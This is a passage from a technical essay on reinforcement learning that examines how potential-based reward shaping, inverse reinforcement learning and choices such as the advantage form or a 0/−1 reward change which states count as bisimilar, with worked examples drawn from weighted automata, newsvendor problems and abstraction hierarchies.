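Fu, Luo and Levine gave this idea its best-known form in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour. Their method learns a function of the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), so that h can absorb any shaping and g is left as the reward. They proved that g matches the true reward up to a constant under several assumptions:

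- the true reward depends only on the state;
- transitions are deterministic;
- the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the learner reproduces its behaviour exactly;
- all states are linked, where two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either in one step, and chains of direct links must connect every pair.

The reason for the link condition is easiest to see with the ordinary advantages. If the reward doesn't depend on the action, it cancels when one compares two actions in the same state:

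A*(s,a) − A*(s,b) = γ · (average V* after a − average V* after b)

With deterministic transitions, the observed preference between a and b gives the difference in V* between the two next states. Following the chains of links gives V* everywhere up to a constant k, which determines R(s) = A*(s,a) + V*(s) − γV*(s') up to (1 − γ)k. The same steps work for Fu, Luo and Levine's demonstrator, with values that include the randomness bonus. In a process that never ends, adding a constant to every reward does not change which states are bisimilar, so the unknown constant does not matter here.

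Without the links, the state-only reward is no longer unique. An example is a ring of four positions where the actions move one step clockwise or anticlockwise. All four positions are bisimilar when the reward is zero everywhere. With γ = 0.5, shaping with a potential of 1 on two opposite positions and 0 on the other two gives a reward of −1 in the first pair and 0.5 in the second, because every move switches between the pairs. The new reward also depends only on the state, and the agent is still indifferent between all actions, but there are now two bisimulation classes. Adding an action that leaves the agent in place links all the positions and makes the state-only reward unique again.

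*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering action-independent rewards, generalising the result of Fu, Luo and Levine. With random transitions, the condition depends on which potentials have the same average over the next state for every action, whatever the current state. If only constant potentials do, the state-only reward is unique up to a constant. The analysis assumes known transition probabilities and a demonstrator with a randomness bonus of known strength. The paper also shows that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine action-dependent rewards. Rolland and colleagues (2022) studied the case of several experts in different environments, which is relevant to what happens when the environment changes.

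None of these results shows that a reward class contains a state-only reward, and most reward classes lack one. The class in the five-state example does, because both actions lead from s1 to u. A reward that ignored the action would make them equally good, but b is better by 1. More generally, with two actions, the values must satisfy one equation per state, and adding a constant to all the values changes none of the equations. There are therefore effectively fewer unknowns than equations, so most sets of advantages have no solution.

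The phrase "depends only on the state" is also ambiguous, because the reward can depend on the state s' the agent arrives in or on the current state s. Shaping an arrival reward g(s') with Φ = −g/γ turns it into g(s)/γ, so the two versions have the same optimal policies, but they can give different bisimulation partitions. Let γ = 0.5, let x have g = 1 and let y and u have g = 0, with every action leading to u. Under the arrival reward, x and y both give 0 at every step, so they are bisimilar. Under the current-state reward, x gives 2 and y gives 0, so they are not. Fu, Luo and Levine's theorem singles out one reward only after the form R(s) has been chosen over R(s').

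### Training aids

Designers often add a potential only to speed up training. The potential of 2 that separated s2 from s1 could have been added for that reason, without any change in the designer's view of the task. If the reward in use decides which states are the same, s1 and s2 would then count as different only because of a training aid.

Defenders of the stated reward can reply that the task reward R and the aid F serve different purposes. The agent can train on R + F while the designer computes the partition from R alone. This is easy if the designer keeps the two terms separate in the code. An agent that trains on the quotient needs shaped rewards that agree within each class, so the designer should compute the quotient from R first and then choose a potential on its classes.

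The reply also changes "as stated" to mean the reward for the intended task rather than the function the agent receives. A single reward function may mix the task with hints, and separating them requires knowing what the designer wanted. A bonus for moving forward, for example, could be the purpose of one robot and a temporary aid for another. The change seems reasonable, provided the designer's intention was specific enough to distinguish the task from the hints.

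### When the reward comes from behaviour

A reward inferred from behaviour has no such record. Choice frequencies in t fit (4,5) and (0,1) equally well, so an observer could treat (0,1) as the task and the difference of 4 as an aid, or treat (4,5) as the task with no aid.

Sometimes an original reward does exist. The demonstrator might be another program, trained on a reward that its designer can look up. A person might have definite preferences over short stretches of experience, and the comparisons that Skalse and colleagues analyse could then recover them. Assuming a state-only reward also narrows the class of candidate rewards. Behaviour can refute this assumption, as it does in the five-state example, but it can't confirm it, because when a state-only reward fits, every shaped version of it fits equally well.

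In other cases the reward may only summarize what someone tends to do, so there is no task reward to distinguish from the training aid. An inference program will still return particular numbers for t, perhaps (4,5), (0,1) or (−1,0), depending on how it breaks ties among equivalent rewards. If its output is treated as the stated reward, whether s1 and t are the same state will depend on that tie-breaking rule.

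## The view that the reward should be chosen to merge the most states

If behaviour doesn't determine the reward, we need a rule for choosing among the candidates. One option is to choose an equivalent reward that merges the most states. A difference between two states then counts as real only if it remains under every equivalent reward. Among rewards connected by potential shaping, such a choice always exists, and it is the advantage form. The rule also has a well-established precedent in automata theory.

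### Pushing weights in automata

In a weighted automaton, arcs connect states, and each arc carries a letter and a number. The automaton reads a string by following the arcs that spell it. If the numbers are costs, the string's cost is their sum along the path. Two states are duplicates if the same strings lead from each of them to the end at the same costs. Merging duplicates is very useful in speech recognition, where automata can have several hundred million states or arcs.

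That test misses some states that could be merged. Mohri gives an example with four states in *Weighted Automata Algorithms*. Every path starts in state 0, passes through state 1 or state 2, and ends in state 3.

| Arcs | Original costs | Costs after pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | a: 0, b: 1, c: 5 | a: 0, b: 1, c: 5 |
| 0 to 2 | d: 0, e: 1 | d: 4, e: 5 |
| 1 to 3 | e: 0, f: 1 | e: 0, f: 1 |
| 2 to 3 | e: 4, f: 5 | e: 0, f: 1 |

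States 1 and 2 differ in the same way as s1 and t in the five-state MDP, with (0,1) in one and (4,5) in the other. Finishing from state 2 always adds 4 more weight than finishing from state 1. Pushing subtracts this 4 from the arcs that leave state 2 and adds it to the arcs that enter. Every string keeps its total weight; "de", for example, goes from 0 + 4 to 4 + 0. States 1 and 2 now have identical arcs to the same place, so they can merge. LRDE's *automaton.push_weights*, a documentation page from a French computing laboratory, shows that minimising the original automaton merges nothing, while pushing first leaves three states.

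The amount to push out of a state q is d(q), the least cost of getting from q to the end. The new cost of an arc is

old cost + d(next state) − d(current state)

and whatever comes out of the starting state goes into an initial cost, which the automaton charges before the first letter. Afterwards, the cheapest way to continue or stop costs nothing in every state. Treating costs as negative rewards makes −d(q) the best total reward from q, so −d is the counterpart of V*. Pushing is then potential shaping with Φ = V* and no discounting.

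Mohri proved that pushing and then minimising as usual, with each pair of letter and cost treated as a single symbol, produces the smallest deterministic automaton that gives every string its original cost. Any other such automaton of that size has the same states and arcs and differs only in how the costs are spread along each path.

Eisner's *Simpler and More General Minimization for Weighted Finite-State Automata* explains why this works. Each state has a function that gives the cost of every way to finish from there. Pushing puts these functions into a canonical form, so that states whose functions differ only in form end up with the same function. Eisner also shows that with some unusual kinds of weight, an automaton has no unique smallest version. *Pushing for Weighted Tree Automata* (Hanneforth, Maletti and Quernheim, 2018) builds the idea into the definition of equivalence. Its automata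 read trees instead of strings and multiply weights instead of adding costs. Two states are equivalent if the weights of all their completions agree up to one common factor. For costs, the common factor becomes a common difference, such as the 4 that separates states 1 and 2.

In an MDP, an action can lead to different states by chance, whereas a letter in these deterministic automata leads to only one. Discounting also changes how much of a state's value carries back to earlier states. Suppose the five-state example gains a state w, in which a leads to s1 and b leads to t, both with no immediate reward. The value of t is 4 higher than that of s1, but the agent gets there one step later, so with γ = 0.5 the difference is only 2 in w. The advantages in w are −2 for a and 0 for b. Once s1 and t merge, both actions in w lead to the same class, and the difference between them remains as a difference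 in reward.

Pushing also preserves the total cost of every string, while shaping lowers every return from s by Φ(s). If the agent always starts in s₀, a single initial reward of V*(s₀), the counterpart of the initial cost in pushing, restores every policy's original value. For example, an agent that starts in t under the advantage form would receive 5 and then lose 1 by choosing a or nothing by choosing b, for totals of 4 and 5, as before. For someone who wants totals from a known starting state, the advantage form loses only V*(s₀), which is easy to store separately.

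### Why no other potential merges more

Mohri's theorem has a counterpart for MDPs, and the proof is short. Suppose s and t are bisimilar under some shaped reward R_Φ, with optimal values V_Φ and Q_Φ.

1. Bisimilar states have equal optimal values, so V_Φ is constant on each class. For every action, s and t have the same expected reward and the same probability of reaching each class. Therefore Q_Φ(s,a) = Q_Φ(t,a).
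2. Subtracting the equal values V_Φ(s) and V_Φ(t) shows that s and t have the same advantages under R_Φ. Shaping leaves advantages alone, so A*(s,a) = A*(t,a) for the original reward too.
3. In the advantage form, the expected reward is A*(s,a), and the transition probabilities are the original ones. The relation that grouped states under R_Φ therefore meets both conditions for a bisimulation under the advantage form.

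The partition for the advantage form comes from the largest bisimulation, which contains this bisimulation, so it also merges s and t. The same argument applies to every potential, so the advantage form merges every pair of states that any potential merges. This is stronger than having the fewest classes. Without this result, one potential might have merged s with t and another t with v, with no potential able to do both, so no choice would have been best.

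The result also covers scaling, which never changes the partition, and S'-redistribution, which doesn't affect expected rewards. It holds when actions may have different names in different states, because matched actions then have equal Q-values and the same proof works. It also holds with terminal states, which must have zero potential, because their optimal value is zero.

The main attraction of the merging rule is that it gives the same partition whichever equivalent reward an inference program returns, because the reward is first converted to advantages. Other standard forms can also give one partition for a whole reward class, so this doesn't show that the advantage form is the only reasonable choice.

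The rule determines the partition but not a unique reward. Adding a potential to the advantage form splits no class if the potential is constant on each class. The rewards that give the coarsest partition are therefore exactly those with potentials of the form V* + Ψ, where Ψ is constant on the classes of the advantage form. In the five-state example, a potential of 4 in t and 0 elsewhere is enough to give the coarsest partition, with classes {s1,s2,t}, {v} and {u}. It changes the rewards in t from (4,5) to (0,1), the same correction as in Mohri's automaton.

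Even these rewards can give different distances between states. If the potential is V* everywhere except in v, where it is 2 instead of 3, then v has the rewards (−2,1). The three classes remain, but the distance from v to the merged class falls from 2 to 1.

### The same reward in work on solving MDPs

Research on algorithms for solving MDPs has also arrived at the advantage form. In *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues (2024) define an operation that raises the value of one state by δ under every policy and adjusts the rewards to match. This is potential shaping with a potential of −δ in that state and 0 elsewhere. They prove that it preserves every action's advantage relative to every policy, which is the gain or loss from taking the action once and then following that policy.

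Subtracting V* from each state's value produces the advantage form, which has been called a normal MDP. An agent can solve it by picking an action with zero reward in each state, without looking ahead.

Two results give the merging view some support. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly switches to the actions with the highest advantage relative to the current policy, makes the same choices for every reward in the class. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates estimates of the optimal values, also makes the same choices if its starting estimates shift along with the rewards. If neither the best policies nor the steps of the main algorithms depend on the potential, it is natural to regard the potential as a feature of how the problem is described. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) goes further and concludes that normalization "does not change the structure of the MDP".

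That is true of advantages and of the ranking of policies, but the bisimulation partition is also structure, and normalising the five-state example reduces it from four classes to three. So the conclusion supports merging only for someone who already accepts that advantages capture all the structure that matters. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more narrowly that the transformation should preserve the relative position of the value functions, which determines the ranking of the policies.

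Baroncini (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, studies these transformations as an abelian group. Applying two potentials in either order has the same effect as applying their sum. From any reward in the class, a single potential is enough to reach any other, up to S'-redistribution, so the group structure does not single out any reward. The advantage form is special only under a further criterion, such as having optimal values of zero or the fewest bisimulation classes.

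### The cost of finding the coarsest partition

Computing the advantage form requires V*, and Mustafin and colleagues point out that nobody can normalise an arbitrary MDP without solving it. This looks like a serious problem for the merging rule, because Dean and Givan wanted smaller models to reduce the computation needed for planning, and a model available only after planning can't do that. The problem is less serious for automata, because finding the least cost to finish is a standard shortest-path problem when costs are ordinary, and a recogniser can use the smaller automaton on any number of strings.

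Mustafin and colleagues avoid the difficulty by approaching the normal form gradually. Their algorithm, Safe Reward Balancing, first subtracts the largest reward from every reward, so that none is positive. Then, in each round, it raises the value of every state by just enough to bring the best reward there to zero, calculating each increase as if the other states' values stayed fixed.

In the five-state example, the first step subtracts 5 from every reward. State u then gives −5 forever, which is worth −10 when γ = 0.5, so the first round raises the value of u by 10 and brings its rewards to zero. This lowers the reward for every move into u by 5, and the best reward in each of the other four states is −5 after this round. The second round raises those best rewards to zero. The rewards are now in advantage form, with (−1,0) in s1, s2 and t, (−3,0) in v and (0,0) in u.

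The algorithm reaches the advantages exactly in this example because the states form levels, with every action leading either back to the same state or to a lower level. Mustafin and colleagues prove that it never needs more rounds than there are levels, which is two here. In other MDPs the rewards may only approach the advantages, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ after n rounds. Bisimulation requires exact equality, so states that should merge can stay separate after every round. A metric handles this better because it puts such states at most 2ε/(1 − γ) apart when every reward is within ε of the correct advantage.

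Finding the exact partition doesn't require V*. The potential can instead be the value V^π of any policy that acts the same way in every state, such as always choosing a. Under the advantage form, this policy has value V^π − V*, which is the same for all states in a class because the policy acts the same way in all of them. So V^π equals V* plus a function Ψ that is constant on each class, and shaping with V^π gives the coarsest partition. In the five-state example, always choosing a has value 4 in t and 0 everywhere else, which is the potential that turned (4,5) into (0,1).

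Finding the value of a fixed policy means solving one linear equation for each state, without searching for the best actions. Similarly, for automata, Hanneforth and colleagues pick one way of finishing for a whole group of states and push its weight out of each state, instead of searching for the best way to finish. The merging rule can therefore be applied before planning, as long as actions keep their names. If actions may have different names in different states, the fixed policy must choose corresponding actions in states that might merge.

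### Hidden symmetries

Joosten and Küfer change rewards to shrink models in this way. An ordinary symmetry merges states as an MDP homomorphism does, renaming actions where necessary. They call a symmetry hidden if it appears only in an equivalent MDP, by which they mean one with the same transition probabilities and the same optimal policies, possibly after renaming states and actions.

The method changes the reward, renames the actions, forms the quotient and then translates the quotient's policy back to the original problem. By Theorem 3.4, an optimal policy of the quotient translates to an optimal policy of the original MDP. This holds because an optimal policy of the quotient gives an optimal policy of the modified MDP, which has the same optimal policies as the original apart from action names. If several actions in one state have merged into one, the translated policy divides the merged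 action's probability equally among them.

In their newsvendor example, a newspaper costs 5 and sells for 7, and demand is one below the forecast, equal to it, or one above it. If these outcomes are equally likely, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Order | Profit, forecast 10 | Profit, forecast 20 | Profit, forecast 15 | Profit relative to ordering the forecast | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
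| One fewer than the forecast | 18 | 38 | 28 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Equal to the forecast | 17.67 | 37.67 | 27.67 | 0 | −0.33 |
| One more than the forecast | 15 | 35 | 25 | −2.67 | −3 |

Profits vary a great deal from day to day, but the differences in profit between the possible orders don't. The best order every day is one paper fewer than the forecast, because an unsold paper loses 5 while an extra sale earns only 2.

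Joosten and Küfer subtract the profit from ordering the forecast, whereas the advantage form subtracts the profit from the best order. The two corrections differ by the same third of a unit every day, so they merge the same states. Joosten and Küfer's version is easier to find. Ordering the forecast would obviously be optimal if demand always matched it, and they use the solution to that simpler problem as the reference policy for the uncertain one.

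The best action in the single merged state translates back into orders of 9, 19 and 14. The merger also helps an agent learning by trial and error, because what it learns on one day then applies whatever the forecast, instead of each distinct forecast posing a separate problem. Joosten and Küfer estimate that learning without the merger takes at least n times as many steps, where n is the number of distinct forecasts. The agent can work out the correction from the forecast alone, so it avoids the confusion caused by merging s1 and t while still receiving the original rewards.

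In a variant of the problem where forecast errors follow a different distribution on each day of a five-day working week, the same procedure leaves five states, one for each day. No potential can merge a Monday with unpredictable demand and a Tuesday with steady demand, because the best orders generally differ, or at least the losses from wrong orders do. States that differ only in the size of the forecast still merge, because that size affects how much money the newsvendor makes but not how far the order should depart from the forecast.

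The method doesn't depend on the exact profit formula either. Joosten and Küfer allow any reward that meets two conditions. First, if forecasts were perfect, it would be optimal to order the forecast plus some fixed offset. Second, the difference in reward between any order and that one must be the same every day. A newsvendor could therefore add penalties for running out of papers and still merge all the days, as long as the penalties depend only on the size of the shortage.

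Joosten and Küfer's version has γ = 0, and they note that a positive discount factor calls for a different change of reward. In this problem, the potential for a day must be the discounted sum of 2F over that day and all later ones, where F is the forecast, so that γΦ(tomorrow) − Φ(today) equals the required −2F for today. If the forecasts repeat in the order 10, 20, 15 forever and γ = 0.5, the potentials are about 54.3, 68.6 and 57.1, and all the days still merge.

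The calculation is this simple only because orders don't affect which state comes next. If unsold stock carried over, the potential would have to account for it, and the days might no longer match. Joosten's doctoral thesis, *Hidden Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), applies the approach to a variant called the stonevendor problem and to a more complicated supply chain.

Joosten and Küfer's theorem covers only optimal policies because they allow more changes of reward than potential shaping. With shaping alone, approximate solutions also carry over, since a policy that falls short of the best by 0.1 in the quotient falls short by the same amount when translated back to the original problem.

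### An objection from two end states

Ignoring the difference between high-sales and low-sales days seems harmless in the newsvendor problem, but the same rule gives a more disturbing result in another small example. In state x, neither action gives an immediate reward. Action a leads to state p, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Action b leads to state q, which gives −1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.5, the values and advantages are as follows.

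| State | Rewards for a and b | V* | Advantages of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, −2) |
| p | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| q | (−1, −1) | −2 | (0, 0) |

The original reward puts each state in its own class. The advantage form merges p and q because all actions are equally good within each state. If p stands for lasting health and q for lasting illness, the advantage form puts both in the same class.

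The advantage form keeps the difference between p and q but attaches it to the choice made in x. State p is worth 4 more than q, and because the agent arrives one step later, the difference is worth 2 in x. Choosing b therefore carries a loss of 2.

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) lists optimal value among the key properties that bisimulation preserves. This is still true of the advantage form, but trivially so, because every optimal value there is zero.

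Defenders of merging can reply that the agent still makes the right choices. In x it should choose a, which is also the optimal action in the quotient. In p and q it has nothing to decide, so confusing them can't lead to a mistake. The quotient also gives the correct loss for every mistake in x, because homomorphisms preserve the value of every policy, as Panangaden and colleagues describe. A policy that chooses b a quarter of the time in x loses 0.5 on average. Adding back V*(x) = 1 gives 0.5, which is the policy's value under the original reward.

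It is possible to say exactly what the merger discards. Suppose a relation is a bisimulation for the advantage form, and V* is also constant on each of its classes. The original expected reward is

R(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V*(s) − γ · (the average of V* over the next state)

Related states match on all three terms, so the relation is also a bisimulation for the original reward. Conversely, states that are bisimilar under the original reward have the same advantages and the same V*. The original partition is therefore the coarsest of the advantage form's bisimulations that never merge states with different V*.

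For a shaped reward, the same statement holds with V* − Φ in place of V*. The choice of potential therefore determines which state values must match within each class, in addition to the advantages. Choosing the reward to merge the most states adds no requirement on state values.

The merging is most extreme when the agent has only one action. Every advantage is then zero, so the advantage form merges all states into one, even if some give much more reward than others. The merged model is still adequate for choosing actions, since there is no choice to make, but it is useless for predicting how much reward the agent will get or for deciding whether to start the process.

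Translating an agent's values into a new model takes more than knowing which choices are good in the old one, but the merged classes are enough if the new model offers the same choices with the same consequences. Suppose the agent discovers that q is really two states, q1 and q2, and that the process alternates between them forever. Both correspond to the merged class of p and q, and choosing b in x still loses 2. The agent therefore still acts correctly, even though the correspondence doesn't show whether q1 is good or bad.

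Now suppose the new model includes a third action in x, c, which also leads to q. In the quotient, a, b and c all lead from x to the same merged class. The old rewards give a a loss of 0 and b a loss of 2, but have no entry for c, and the quotient doesn't determine which of the two losses c should have. Under the original reward, q gives −1 forever, so choosing c loses 2, as b does.

The agent could avoid the problem by recording V* for the old model's states and using it to evaluate new actions, but it would then have to distinguish p from q again, because V* is 2 at p and −2 at q. Although the coarsest partition is enough to translate the decisions already in the old model, a new decision between p and q requires the values that the partition left out.

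## The view that only optimal behaviour should count

The advantage form merges the most states among rewards connected by shaping. The choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent reveal this class of rewards, but an observer who sees only which actions are optimal learns less. Rewards of (0,3) and (2,3) in state v fit that observer's evidence equally well, so the observer can't determine the size of the gap between b and a, just as they can't determine the overall level of reward. Anyone who ignores the difference of 4 between s1 and t because behaviour doesn't reveal it should, for the same reason, ignore the difference between a gap of 3 in v and a gap of 1 in s1.

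This argument is serious because it requires only that the merging view be consistent. If the reward class contains every reward with the same optimal policies, its members all have the same set of optimal actions in each state. They have nothing else in common, since by the theorem of Skalse and colleagues any reward with those optimal actions belongs to the class. The sets of optimal actions and the transition probabilities should therefore determine which states are equivalent.

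### A reward of 0 or −1

One reward function in the class assigns 0 to every optimal action and −1 to every other action, so it encodes only these sets. It belongs to the class because it satisfies the condition for optimality-preserving transformations with Ψ = 0, which requires only that no reward is above zero and that exactly the optimal actions get zero.

In the five-state example, the new rewards are (−1,0) in s1, s2, t and v, and (0,0) in u. Every action leads to u, so the partition is {s1,s2,t,v} and {u}. The advantage form had three classes because it kept v separate.

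No reward in the class gives a coarser partition than the 0/−1 reward. The proof follows the one for the advantage form, with sets of optimal actions in place of advantages. If two states are bisimilar under some reward in the class, they have the same optimal actions, so the 0/−1 reward merges them too. This includes states that are bisimilar under the advantage form, so the 0/−1 reward keeps every merger that shaping can produce.

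Any other fixed penalty would do as well as −1, but a penalty that varied between states could split classes again.

Finding this partition, unlike finding the advantage form's, requires knowing the optimal actions. A designer could use the advantage form's partition to shrink the model, solve the smaller model, and then merge more states.

### Five levels of abstraction

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman compared several ways of merging states and arranged them in five levels, from finest to coarsest. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the levels and the main results. In the table, Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. The last three columns give the smallest possible number of classes in the five-state example under the original reward and two shaped versions of it.

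| Level | What the states in a class must share | Original | Φ(s2) = 2, zero elsewhere | Φ = V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Expected rewards and chances of reaching each class, for every action | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Q^π | Q^π for every action and every policy | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Q* | Q* for every action | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| a* | An optimal action, and its value | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| π* | An optimal action | 1 | 1 | 1 |

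*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) points out that the model level is bisimulation. This level is finer than the Q^π level only if the policies act alike in merged states. For instance, a policy that acts differently in s1 and s2 would give different Q^π values to bisimilar states that lead to them.

In general, shaping leaves only the π* level unchanged. It changes the rewards compared at the model level and subtracts Φ(s) from the values compared at the next three levels, but the π* level compares neither rewards nor values. The last column shows that with Φ = V*, every optimal value becomes zero, so requiring equal values at the a* level no longer excludes anything, and a* merges exactly the same states as π*.

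The π* level is coarser than bisimulation under the 0/−1 reward. It can group u with the other states because b is one of the optimal actions in u, whereas bisimulation under the 0/−1 reward requires the whole sets of optimal actions to match. The π* level also ignores where the actions lead. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) studies a simulated taxi that must pick up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drop them off at another. The destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi, so the π* level can ignore it until then. Bisimulation generally can't, whichever equivalent reward it uses, because picking up the passenger leads to states where the best action depends on the destination.

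### What fails at the coarsest level

In a proof about competing aims for abstraction, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the π* abstraction as the smallest that preserves the optimal policy. But a partition that can express an optimal policy may not be enough to find one.

Walsh and colleagues merge the states in each class by averaging their rewards and transitions. They report that an optimal policy for the merged model is also optimal in the original MDP at the first four levels, but may not be at the π* level. Q-learning, which estimates Q* from experience, converges to an optimal policy at the first three levels. At the a* level, its estimates may never converge unless the agent explores with a fixed policy, though they still lead to the right choices. For example, two merged states with rewards of (0,3) and (2,3) for actions a and b agree on the value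 of b, but the estimate for a drifts between 0 and 2 depending on which state the agent visits more. At the π* level, Q-learning can converge to estimates that favour a suboptimal action.

Jong and Stone give a small example of the failure. In simplified form, action a in state x gives no reward and leads to g, where either action ends the episode with a reward of 3. Action b in x gives a reward of 1 and leads to h, where a ends the episode with a reward of 0 and b ends it with a reward of 1. Without discounting, a is better in x, with a total of 3 against 2. Since b is optimal in both g and h, the π* level can merge them. Both actions in x then lead to the same class, and b looks better because it gives an immediate reward of 1.

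Changing the reward along with the partition removes this failure. The advantages are (0,−1) in x, (0,0) in g and (−1,0) in h, and here they equal the 0/−1 reward. If g and h have equal weight, their merged class has average rewards of (−0.5,0). A planner now chooses a in x and b in the merged class, which is optimal.

The same holds for any MDP. Under the advantage form or the 0/−1 reward, an optimal action shared by a whole class has an average reward of zero. An action that is wrong in even one member has a negative average, provided every member has some weight. The best value of every class is therefore zero, however merging has changed the transitions. The result for planning at the a* level supports the same conclusion, because a* and π* coincide when all optimal values are zero. The planner is misled when coarse classes are combined with rewards that give their members different values.

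However, one must know the optimal actions to write down such a reward. Jong and Stone instead use the coarse classes to transfer knowledge between similar tasks. Their agent learns in one task which details don't affect the best action. In the next task, it can also use an option, a course of action lasting several steps, during which it ignores those details. The agent keeps its original actions and learns where the option helps, so wrongly merging states need not prevent it from finding an optimal policy.

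Walsh and colleagues compare the levels in a grid world whose states include a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour and incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. The Q* level must keep the colour because it affects that penalty, while the a* level keeps only X and Y. The π* level keeps only X, and planning then gives a suboptimal policy. For tasks with d colours and d counter values, the number of states grows with d² without merging and with d at the Q* level, and doesn't grow at the other two. Most of the reduction from Q* to a* comes from no longer recording the penalty for a mistake.

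### A metric built on optimal actions

Merging states by their optimal actions also has a graded version. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy similarity metric, which replaces the difference in rewards with a difference between optimal policies:

d(x,y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ W(d)

Here π*(x) gives the probability of each action in state x under an optimal policy, and D measures the distance between two such distributions. For a finite set of actions, D can be half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. W(d) is the Wasserstein distance, computed using d, between the next-state distributions from x and y under the optimal policy. Two states are close if the policy acts similarly in both and continues to act similarly in the states that follow.

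The argument against comparing rewards is that an agent in a new environment needs to know what to do, and the same behaviour can earn different rewards in different environments. A reward-based metric separates states that call for the same behaviour but earn different rewards, which prevents the agent from reusing what it has learned. The single-policy variant of the bisimulation metric can also make the opposite error. If action a is optimal in one state and action b in another, and both earn a reward of 1 and end the episode, this variant assigns the two states a distance of zero.

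In the five-state example, s1, s2, t and v are all at distance zero from each other under the policy similarity metric. The distance from u to these states is zero if the optimal policy used chooses b in u, and 1 if it chooses a. The metric therefore needs a rule for ties, such as choosing evenly among all optimal actions. With that rule, the metric is the same for every reward that has the same optimal policies.

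Agarwal and colleagues tested the metric on a game in which an agent moves right across the screen and must jump over an obstacle at the right moment. They created 286 tasks by varying the obstacle's position and the floor's height, and used 18 of them for training. The agent learned by imitating optimal behaviour, while an additional training objective made its internal representations of states more similar when those states were close under the metric. The training tasks were spread widely over the range of possible tasks, confined to a narrow part of it, or picked at random. With random filters applied to the images to make learning more robust, the agents solved the following percentages of the test tasks.

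| Training method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images only | 51 | 34 | 71 |
| With a reward-based bisimulation metric | 41 | 17 | 33 |
| With the policy similarity metric | 87 | 52 | 83 |

Adding the reward-based metric made the results worse in all three settings. But the policy similarity metric wasn't enough by itself. Without altered images, agents trained with it solved only 9% of the tests in the narrow setting, about the same as with ordinary regularisation. In a second test, on simulated robots with distracting background videos, the metric improved scores on all six tasks, including a rise from 549 to 789 out of 1,000 for walking.

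These experiments are good evidence that optimal actions are a better guide than rewards for transferring a skill. They provide less evidence on whether the severity of mistakes can be ignored, at least in the jumping game, where a badly timed jump ends the attempt and the serious mistakes are about equally bad.

Later work has used both kinds of comparison. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) trains a robot's vision system to group camera images only if they require the same decision. In simulation, the full method beat plain imitation under every type of visual change tested, although this result doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping rule. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) still compares rewards.

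*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) suggests caution about crediting either kind of metric with an agent's success. It tests five methods that learn reward-based metrics, along with simpler baselines, in 370 combinations of task and noise. When Luo and colleagues isolated the metric's own training objective, it contributed little to filtering out irrelevant noise. Training the representation to predict its own next value helped more. Because all five metrics compare rewards, the study doesn't show whether comparing actions would have worked better. Luo and colleagues also point out that a single-policy metric may separate two observations that differ only in noise, even if the policy is optimal. The policy similarity metric has the same weakness when a policy chooses different but equally good actions in two such observations.

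### The cost of mistakes

The obvious objection is that s1 and v now count as the same state, although choosing a loses 1 in s1 and 3 in v. Someone who thinks only optimal behaviour should count can reply that an optimal agent never chooses a in either state, so it never incurs these losses. Optimal demonstrations don't reveal them either. This reply is correct, but only for an agent that makes no mistakes.

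Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 acts on the 0/−1 reward instead of the original. It chooses action a in v about 27% of the time instead of 5%, and its average loss there rises from 0.14 to 0.81. Raising β to 3 would restore the original frequency in v, but the agent would then take the same care in s1, where a mistake matters less. If taking care requires effort, the agent needs to know which states warrant more of it.

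The 0/−1 reward can also rank flawed policies in the wrong order. Suppose the agent starts in s1, t or v with equal probability. A policy that errs only in v loses 1 on average, while a policy that errs in both s1 and t loses only 2/3. Counting mistakes instead reverses the order, since the first policy then loses 1/3 on average and the second loses 2/3. Skalse and colleagues observe that learning algorithms often miss the best policy in practice, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just the set of best ones.

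Bounds based on differences in behaviour have the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues prove one for an agent that copies the optimal action from the closest known state. The agent's total discounted disagreement with the optimal policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the initial distance, or three times when γ = 0.5. This limits how often the agent errs, but not how much reward it loses. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the reward lost when a policy reacts differently to altered images, and the bound grows with the difference in the policy's action probabilities. But converting the frequency of errors into lost reward requires a limit on how much reward each error loses. For example, a 10% chance of choosing a loses 0.1 in s1 and 0.3 in v. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity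 Between Markov Decision Processes*, keep rewards in their metric, which lets them bound the loss from transferring a policy directly.

Simplifying a model can force a trade-off. Add a state y with rewards (1,0), in which both actions lead to u. Suppose the agent has so little memory that it must choose the same action in y and v. If it visits y and v equally often, always choosing b loses 0.5 on average and always choosing a loses 1.5. The original reward therefore favours b, but under the 0/−1 reward the two choices tie, because each is wrong in one state.

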